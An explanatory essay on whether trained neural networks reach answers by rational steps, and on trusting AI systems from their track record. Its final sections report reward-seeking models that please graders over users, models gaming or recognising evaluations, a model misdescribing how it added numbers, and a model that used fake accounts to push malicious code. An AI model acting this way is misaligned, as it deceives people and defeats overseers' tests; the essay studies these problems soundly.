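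If children do have the kind of device he imagined, it may select the hypotheses they consider, which are built into these models from the start. Gibson and Wexler's learner starts with eight grammars, and the word learners consider only whole objects of familiar kinds. A child might arrive at such a short list for good reasons or for bad ones, such as the sound of the word for "water". Researchers could test this by teaching two groups of children versions of an invented language that differ only in the sound of one unrelated word, then checking whether the groups learn different rules from the same ambiguous sentences.

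## What has been found inside trained neural networks

A neural network is a learning mechanism whose internal steps researchers can examine, which nobody in 1979 could do with a child learning grammar. It consists of many numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Researchers can record every intermediate number and change any of them to see how the output is affected. Most networks are still opaque in practice because there are so many of these numbers, but researchers have worked out parts of what some networks do.

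Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or turns on a taxi ride, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

A network may work rationally while training sets its weights but not when the trained network receives an input, or the reverse. Similarly, the berry-eating population followed Bayes' rule even though each animal in it had a fixed reaction.

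### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is called gradient descent. In the simplest network, with one weight for each cue and squared error as the measure, gradient descent is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule for the toddler and her toy. In large networks, the same method adjusts millions or billions of weights at once.

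None of these steps compares a hypothesis with its rivals, and training often uses the same examples many times. One of the networks below, which predicts the orbits of planets, went through its data 25 times. If the passenger on the train counted a single dialect word 25 times, she would be practically certain that the stranger was a northerner, when the right probability is 0.57. Gradient descent can reuse examples without this mistake because it does not adjust degrees of belief, which also makes it hard to call it Bayesian updating. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly argues that a trained network whose predictions agree with Bayes' rule may have got its weights in a way that does not follow the rule.

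Training can still be as-if rational. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes networks trained on a limited number of tasks. They first behave like a predictor that can handle any task of the same general kind, and after long training they behave more like one that has memorised the training tasks. A Bayesian might make the same shift if she started with a low prior for the hypothesis that only these tasks ever occur, then came to accept it as she kept seeing the same ones.

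### Probabilities in the activations

The case for rational steps is stronger in trained networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that learns only to predict the next symbol also tracks the process that produces the symbols. They generated their data with hidden Markov models, which move between a few hidden states and output a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols.

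The simplest example is a process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats these three steps forever. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three steps comes next, but she can use Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each, and these three probabilities make up her belief state.

| Symbols seen so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random symbol is due | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
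|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Before reading anything, she has no idea where she is in the cycle, and after reading 1, 0, 1 she is sure, yet she assigns the same probabilities to the next symbol in both cases. A network that kept only its prediction for the next symbol would lose this difference and predict later symbols less accurately.

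Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on other processes of this kind and recorded their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes from an input. They used linear regression to look for a weighted sum of activations that matched each probability in the ideal observer's belief state. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression produced almost the same fractal from the 64 activations of the network's last layer. It also worked when the researchers fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the regression had not just forced the activations into the expected shape.

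A second process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. They closely matched the distances between the true belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly matched the differences between next-symbol predictions (0.31), which shows that the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol.

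This is good evidence that the probabilities are in the activations, but not that the network reaches them by anything like Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues say they did not test for a mechanism that carries out the updates. Good prediction also doesn't require activations of this kind, since a hand-built transformer solves the two-bit problem perfectly without them.

In a follow-up from the same group, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied the updating steps. Bayes' rule takes one symbol at a time, with each update starting from the result of the last, but a transformer processes all the symbols in parallel. They modified the equations for ideal updating to account for this, and the modified equations predicted in detail how attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information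 from earlier tokens, would behave. They describe the result as a parallel version of partial Bayesian inference. This is probably the best evidence that a trained network can satisfy the second assumption, at least in part.

Such networks can also be very accurate. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers matched the exact posterior with an error of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a bit, on tasks they could not have solved by memorising. Simpler networks of the same capacity had much larger errors.

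All these processes are far simpler than language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a case closer to ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. After about 20 tokens on average, the nudge changed to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. An ideal observer who knew how the nudging worked could name the current direction 76 percent of the time. A regression on the new network's activations was right 58 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing.

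But most of this success did not depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the nudge could jump to any direction, and it still reached 52 percent on the original documents. Both networks could recognise a direction from its effects on the text. Only the first network's lead of a few points suggests that it combined this evidence with what it had learned about how the direction changes.

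### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from its input while its weights stay the same. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model usually supplies the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and several have proposed that it is roughly Bayesian.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the proposal with data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian who treats the order as irrelevant can't learn anything by imagining more tosses. Suppose she starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and then sees 3 heads in 5 tosses. Her probability for heads on the next toss is 4/7. If she imagines that it comes up heads, her probability for the toss after that rises to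 5/8, and if she imagines tails it falls to 4/8. On average it stays the same:

4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 4/8 = 4/7

To test language models for the martingale property, Falck and colleagues gave them 50 coin tosses, had them generate 25 or 100 more, and checked whether the average changed along the way. They used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023 or earlier.

Most of the models passed over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted over 100. Falck and colleagues had expected some drift on long runs because small errors build up. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22 percent chance of going wrong within 25 tosses and a 63 percent chance within 100. The other experiments give stronger evidence because the models failed on runs shorter than 100. When the data were numbers scattered around an average of −1, every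 model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over 50 further numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed over 40 further patients in a task about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference by someone who treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, but they don't show that the models break the laws of probability. A model that gives a probability to every possible next token also gives one to every whole sequence, and its later predictions follow from these by ordinary conditional probability. So each of these models makes the same predictions as some Bayesian who thinks the order matters, much as another predictor matches the Bayesian that Belot built around it. A prior on which order matters is odd for a coin but not for ordinary text, where order nearly always does matter.

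Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models fail as exact Bayesians and measure how many extra bits a model needs, compared with a Bayesian, to encode the next symbol. After 256 symbols, each a 0 or a 1, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights needed 0.020 extra bits, and one with 14 billion needed 0.011. The researchers had mixed 1 percent of random guessing into the models' predictions, which prevents very large penalties. For comparison, a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.58 when the right probability is 0.5 needs about 0.02 extra bits.

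The smaller model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian's by about 0.04 on average. That difference adds little to the length of a message, but it is much larger than the difference from counting the 1s and dividing by 256, which is no more than about 0.002. The models do better than counting when there are few examples, because they assign some probability to a symbol that has not appeared yet, as a Bayesian would, while counting assigns it none.

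By 2026, some researchers were treating the martingale property as a goal for models rather than a description of them. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a paper on stabilising a model's answers, the property guarantees that the probabilities behind the model's successive answers to a question converge. In-context learning often gives nearly Bayesian predictions on simple problems, but nobody has shown that it follows Bayes' rule on ordinary prompts.

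### Sums by partial rules

Arithmetic has a standard procedure that always works, so it is a good place to look for a network that gets right answers in some other way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced simple sums through several language models and found no general method of adding. Instead, many neurons each responded to a pattern in the numbers, such as the answer lying in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. The models' answers came mostly from the combined effect of these neurons.

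*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, added 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, another found its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers had seen inside it.

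Children don't learn to add this way, but the method isn't irrational. Somebody who knows that a sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5 can conclude that it is 95. A network's method of combining its partial rules also has the form of Bayes' rule. It adds the scores for each answer, then converts them to probabilities with a formula in which adding scores multiplies odds. Suppose the answer could be anything from 0 to 199, and one rule multiplies the odds of every number in the nineties by 100 while another does the same for every number ending in 5. Then 95 gets a weight of 10,000, the 28 numbers that satisfy only one rule get 100 each, and the other 171 get 1 each. The probability of 95 is 10,000 ÷ 12,971, or about 77 percent. A Bayesian with two independent pieces of evidence would do the same calculation.

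A collection of partial rules works only where training has supplied enough of them, whereas carrying the one works for numbers of any length. These models would therefore probably fail on sums much longer than those they were trained on, though this is inferred from how they work and neither study showed it.

### What a capable agent must contain

Ngo's version of Blockhead acts perfectly for a million years by looking everything up. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems at first to rule out such a machine. The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states and unchanging rules, where the agent can see every state and eventually get from any state to any other. If the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent at every goal in a large class of multi-step goals, its choices can be used to estimate how likely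 each action is to lead to each result. The estimates get better as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. An agent that is good only at immediate goals need not reveal these probabilities.

The proof relies on asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a door sticks, and only the agent has tried it. An observer can offer the agent two goals for its next 100 pushes, opening the door more than 50 times or opening it 50 times or fewer, and see which it chooses. The observer can then ask again with 60, 70 and so on. If the agent stops choosing "more than" at around 70, the door probably opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

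The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent has information about its world, but not that it reasons with that information, so the conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. A table like Blockhead's, with the best action for every goal in every situation, would meet all the conditions, and one could recover the door's 70 percent from it too. The theorem's conclusion is close to what Yudkowsky's argument established. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything.

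Succeeding at a whole class of goals is also a demanding requirement. A network that does one job well doesn't meet it, and could lack even basic information about its surroundings.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such a gap. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences listing the start, the destination and then each turn, such as "north" or "south-west". They trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks through the streets, and gave neither a map. When they tested the first transformer on new pairs of places, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible.

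Vafa and colleagues argue that a high share of legal moves proves little. In their example game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

Their own test used pairs of routes that end at the same corner with the same destination, so the same turns must be possible after both. The network trained on shortest routes passed only 10 percent of the time, and the one trained on random walks passed 50 percent of the time. The researchers also drew the map implied by the second network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

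They then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of rides that still reached the destination by legal turns.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of turns, 31 percent of rides failed. Roughly a third of 40-turn rides would include a detour at that rate, so the network seems to have almost never recovered from even one detour.

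Vafa and colleagues concluded that these failures came from incoherent maps, but this now looks wrong for the network trained on random walks. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined that network's activations. For 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least nine times out of ten. In 89 percent of cases, they could also read off which intersection a legal turn would lead to.

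The network uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to indicate a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. In 200 sampled cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93 percent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and an edit towards a random intersection worked only 8 percent of the time. The researchers also found a kind of compass that indicates the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but could seldom reach distant places.

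The network fails when it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. These conditions make up 5.4 percent of the test and only 0.1 percent of the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides completed despite frequent detours rose from 63 to 72 percent.

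So bad outputs are no better a guide to a mechanism than good ones. A driver with an excellent map will still give strange directions if she keeps forgetting which street she is on.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and two of his co-authors carried out a related test with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, recording each one as a list of positions. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had found the law that produced them, Newton's law of gravity:

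force ∝ (mass of sun × mass of planet) ÷ distance²

Researchers trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. If the network had been using Newton's law, the program should have found that law easily. Instead, it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), didn't include distance. The same search recovered the right law for a comparison model that received the masses and relative positions directly.

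Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, without encoding that token 3,500 was next to token 3,501. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers, added a little random noise during training, and simplified the task to a single planet on a perfect ellipse. They also varied how many past positions a network could use.

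A regression could recover the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999) from the activations of the network given only 2 positions. With 100 positions, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998). The first network had apparently found something like Newton's method, and the second something like that of Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits decades before Newton explained them.

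The Keplerian network made better predictions. Newton's method calculates the next position as roughly twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus a correction for gravity, so random errors in the two positions produce an error about 2.2 (√5) times as large in the prediction. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out most of the errors.

Kepler's method was good science, so using it does not make a network irrational. The network has learned the regularity that its task rewarded. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training. A comet moving fast enough to escape the sun would be a fair test, because the same law of gravity applies but the comet's path is not an ellipse.

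### Predicting failure on new inputs

The taxi networks provide the most direct evidence on whether a missing structure leads to failure on new kinds of input. Beckmann and colleagues compared five of them. In their detour test, about three quarters of the time, a program forced the taxi to take the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The program stopped doing this when the taxi had just enough turns left to reach its destination.

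| Network | Intersections readable from activations | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with random variations | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small network with an extra training goal | 99.9% | 78.5% |

The networks with poor maps almost always failed, and those with good maps usually succeeded. But the networks with good maps also had different training. Random rides often go the wrong way, so they contain something like detours, while rides along the shortest route contain no wrong turns. One could have guessed from the training alone which networks would cope. Among the three networks with good maps, the large one failed on nearly 37 percent of rides and the small ones on about 22 percent, although their maps were about equally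 good. The theory does not easily explain this difference.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, avoided the problem of different training. They trained hundreds of small transformers on simple tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly, although the rules gave different answers on new kinds of input. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each network would follow on the new ones. However, when the researchers disabled parts of the networks, some of these patterns turned out to work against the rule they predicted. Similarly, a street full of umbrellas is a good sign that people are getting wet, though umbrellas keep people dry. Researchers can therefore sometimes predict what a network will do from its internal workings without understanding how it does it.

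Researchers who study the insides of networks are cautious about how much these findings show. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that a proposed mechanism should have to predict what a network does when the usual shortcuts fail, since an explanation that fits only familiar data may be an illusion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says detecting such failures from a network's insides is still a significant challenge.

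There is strong evidence that a network can score almost perfectly and still fail on slightly different inputs, because Vafa and colleagues produced such failures directly. There is much weaker evidence that lacking a rational procedure predicts these failures. It comes from small networks with narrow tasks, and having a rational procedure did not guarantee success. In each case, success depended on whether the network's method suited the new input. An ellipse describes another planet's orbit but not the path of an escaping comet, and partial rules for addition are enough to solve 36 + 59. To predict where a network will fail, one has to know which method it uses, not just that the method is irrational.

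## Trusting a learned system on its record

People who use a trained network seldom know what method it follows, but they can find out how often it has been right. Doctors have long trusted drugs on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain, and few people think they were wrong to. If a mechanism can reach correct answers without rational steps, perhaps a good record is enough to justify trusting an opaque system.

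### The case for judging by results

Goldman's theory of justified belief, process reliabilism, supports this idea. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), he compared ways of forming beliefs that people approve of, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, with ones they don't, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. He argued that the first group mostly leads to true beliefs, while the second often leads to false ones. On this theory, a woman who remembers where she parked is justified in her belief even if she knows nothing about how memory works and has never asked herself whether hers is reliable.

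The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day it makes him believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought Norman irrational to believe this, however reliable his power. But the objection hardly applies to somebody who trusts a machine because of its record. If Norman had written down a thousand of his hunches and found that every one was true, he would have an excellent reason to believe the next. That reason would be an inference from past cases to a new one, which he could make well or badly. So a person who trusts a mechanism on its record has to reason rationally, even if the mechanism can reach correct answers without doing so.

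Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends Goldman's theory to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true or at least adequate for their purpose. Advocates of transparency, the rival view, hold that people must be able to see how the algorithm arrived at its output. During the pandemic, for example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. An advocate of transparency would examine the system's chart of links between drugs, genes and diseases, and find that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán looks instead for evidence of reliability, such as the search method's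 long record of success on similar charts.

For Durán, reliability is a propensity, which means that it concerns what an algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases. A record is only one sign of it. He sorts the signs, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

| Type of indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, comparison of outputs with independent data, tests on unfamiliar data, treatment of errors |
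| Scientific practice | Fit between the algorithm's categories and established theory, knowledge of the experts who build and supervise it |
| Social construction | Debate, replication of results, acceptance or rejection by scientists and the public |

No single indicator is decisive, and the importance of each varies from case to case. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation, did badly on technical performance. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no separate safety mechanism to catch software faults. An inspector could have noticed these weaknesses before the first accident without tracing the program's calculations.

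Durán's main example is a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 photographs to tell the faces of criminals from those of other people. The network's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954. Durán mistakenly takes this to mean that the network was right about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so their procedure alone did not produce the high score. Durán still argues that nobody should believe the network's classifications, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects it with the distance between someone's eyes.

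Durán is right about the classifier but underrates transparency, which he thinks would be little help here. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that the network was detecting smiles. The criminals' photographs were official ones, while the others came from the web, where people tend to post flattering pictures. Someone who could see what the network responded to could have checked this, and Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency might say so. Fit with established science is also an imperfect indicator, because a network that had found a real but unknown regularity would lack it at first.

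### What a clean record proves

The value of a record is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a system is wrong in a proportion p of cases, and that testers draw n cases independently from the ones it will face. The chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

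The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, p is about 0.1 percent. If the true error rate were at least that high, a clean run would happen at most one time in twenty, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. A single error in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16 percent.

The calculation works for any mechanism, whatever its steps, but it is little help in judging the risk of rare disasters. A clinic in Texas had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before the clinic's first overdose in 1986. Five hundred treatments without an overdose support an error rate below 0.6 percent, which still allows about one overdose in every 170 patients. To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need 3 million tests without an error.

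The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 questions are really 100 questions in thirty wordings each, and a system that gets one wording right nearly always gets the others right, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests. The limit on the system's error rate is then about 3 percent. Choosing a system because it passed causes a similar problem. Suppose a company has twenty versions of a program, each wrong in 2 percent of cases, and tries each on 100 new cases. Each version has a 13 percent chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is 94 percent. The company might well release that version, although it is no better than the other nineteen.

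### A mark on the scan

All of this assumes that the tests come from the same range of cases as later use. Suppose that a group of hospitals wants a network to detect a lung disease. In most of these hospitals, radiographers X-ray the sickest patients in bed, using a portable scanner that leaves a small mark on the image. One network has learned to look for the mark. It is right 99 percent of the time where the mark goes with the disease, and 50 percent of the time elsewhere, which is no better than tossing a coin. If 90 percent of the test images come from hospitals where the mark is informative, its score is:

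0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

A second network ignores the mark, examines the lungs, and is right 92 percent of the time everywhere.

| Images from hospitals where the mark is informative | Network that uses the mark | Network that examines the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 94% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 0% | 50% | 92% |

Anyone who compared the two on the 90/10 mix would pick the first network, which would be useless in a hospital that had no portable scanner. Testing on ten million images from the same mix would only confirm the 94 percent more precisely. Breaking the score down by hospital would expose the weakness, because out of 1,000 images, the first network gets 9 of the 900 from one group wrong and 50 of the 100 from the other.

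Something very similar happened with COVID-19. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and two colleagues studied networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so any difference between the collections helped the networks tell infected from uninfected patients. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of the space above a patient's shoulders. The networks also responded to the letters radiographers use to mark left and right on an image. They did very well on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. Also in 2021, Michael Roberts and his colleagues reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 systems and judged none of the systems fit for clinical use. In some of the studies the uninfected patients were small children, so a network could have done well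 just by recognising a child's chest.

### Right by luck

Vandenburgh thinks such cases reveal a gap in reliabilism. He argues that even if the COVID classifier were right often enough to count as reliable, its users would not know that its answers were correct, and they should not trust it without that knowledge. He compares the classifier to a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Somebody who happens to look at the clock at 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, since clocks are generally reliable, but she doesn't know the time.

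On a popular account of knowledge, she doesn't know the time because her belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person still holds it. If she had looked five minutes later, she would still have believed that it was 8:14, and she would have been wrong. A diagnosis that depends on the space above the shoulders is unsafe too, because the patient could easily have stood a little lower.

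Vandenburgh also uses a well-known legal example in which a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about who is to blame is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right in most such cases, yet few people think a court should find the company liable on that evidence alone.

This sets the standard for trust too high. Courts have special reasons to want more than good odds, since they impose penalties on particular people. A doctor is right to prescribe a drug that helps 80 percent of patients if nothing better is available, even though she doesn't know that it will help this one. But Vandenburgh is right that an overall score doesn't show whether a particular answer would stay the same after a small, irrelevant change. Testers can check this without understanding the network by cropping the space above the shoulders, or covering the scanner's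 mark, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

A reliabilist can accept such tests as evidence. She might say that safety is just reliability over a wider set of cases, including some that never happened. She then has to decide how wide the set should be.

### Which cases count?

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used it to argue against reliabilism in 1998. The process behind any belief fits many descriptions, each of which can have a different success rate. Suppose a doctor reads one diagnosis from the network that uses the mark. The network is right on 94 percent of all the test images. On images from hospitals like hers, the figure might be 99 percent or 50 percent. On images exactly like the one it just diagnosed, the figure is 100 percent or zero. All these figures are correct, and a reliabilist needs a reason to prefer one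 of them.

Stefan Buijsman considered how to measure the reliability of AI systems in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2022). He pointed out that these systems are typically reliable only over a limited range of inputs, so nearly all of them would be judged unreliable if every possible input counted. He proposed counting only cases in which the input is similar to the actual one and leads to the same belief.

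The first restriction deals with a case that Vandenburgh raises against reliabilism. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that rarely flags anyone will nearly always be right, even if its answers have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a model flags 100 of 10,000 patients at random. About 2 of those will be ill, as will about 198 of the patients it didn't flag. It has made about 296 mistakes, so it is right about 97 percent of the time. But only about 2 percent of the patients it flags are ill, and this is the figure that matters to a patient it has flagged.

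The second restriction fits Durán's observation that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but at hospitals in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Doctors at a New York cancer hospital had trained the system, so its agreement with American doctors was partly a product of that training, or what Quine called a "put-up job." For the same reason, the disagreement abroad doesn't prove that its advice was bad for patients there.

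Similarity is harder to judge than Buijsman's proposal suggests. Two X-rays of men of the same age and build look alike to a doctor, but if only one has the scanner's mark, they are different to a network that relies on the mark. To know which past cases resemble the present one, people need some idea of what the network responds to. The no-free-lunch theorems show why this is a general problem. Without an assumption that connects the tested cases to untested ones, a record favours no prediction about the untested cases over any other.

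Transparency is useful even to a reliabilist, because it can help her judge how far a system's record extends. For example, Beckmann and his colleagues looked inside the taxi network trained on random walks and learned on which rides it tends to lose its position, which they could not have learned from its overall score.

### High scores and true answers

Training changes a network in whatever way raises its score, and a high score does not always mean true answers. Many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's answers and a computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the grader marks answers to 1,000 questions and is wrong about 20 of them. A model that always gives the true answer scores 980, while one that always gives the answer the grader marks as correct scores 1,000,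 so training slightly favours the second model. If testers use the same grader, the second model's record will be perfect, even on a subject where the grader is wrong about 300 questions in 1,000 and 30 percent of the model's answers are therefore false.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell such models apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. Ordinary tests would not reveal this change, because the grader usually rewards what users want. The experiment covered only one run of one model, and beliefs taught this way may not affect a model as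 its other beliefs do. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that aim to please the grader, but not that most models are like this.

The same doubt applies to tests of how models behave. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies publish results on various such tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

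### Agreement between models

People who cannot check an answer themselves often ask a second model, or a third. This works well if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose three such models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90 percent of the time. All three will be right on 72.9 percent of questions and all wrong on 0.1 percent, so a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 730.

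Now suppose that 5 percent of questions mislead all three models, perhaps because they learned the same error from the same websites. On the remaining questions they err independently, just often enough to keep each model's accuracy at 90 percent. A unanimous answer is now wrong about one time in 17. Asking a hundred models would not help, because the same questions would mislead them all. Each model's record is the same in both situations, so nobody could tell from the records which situation they were in.

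Real models do not make errors independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself.

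Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models get only the hardest ones wrong, and a hard question often has one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Whatever the cause, the problem is the same for someone who relies on agreement between models, because she is most likely to ask for a second opinion on a hard question.

### Suspecting a test

The ability to recognise a test undermines a system's record more directly, because the difference between tests and ordinary use can then affect how the system behaves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

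Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96 percent of the 3,000 tests on its clean record. Only the other 120 tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, those 120 tests support an upper limit of 2.5 percent on its rate of bad behaviour in that situation, rather than the 0.1 percent calculated from all 3,000. Even the 2.5 percent limit is optimistic if the model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

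A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes good results hard to interpret, though it does no harm if it doesn't change what the model does or if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real programmer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in the same situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested.

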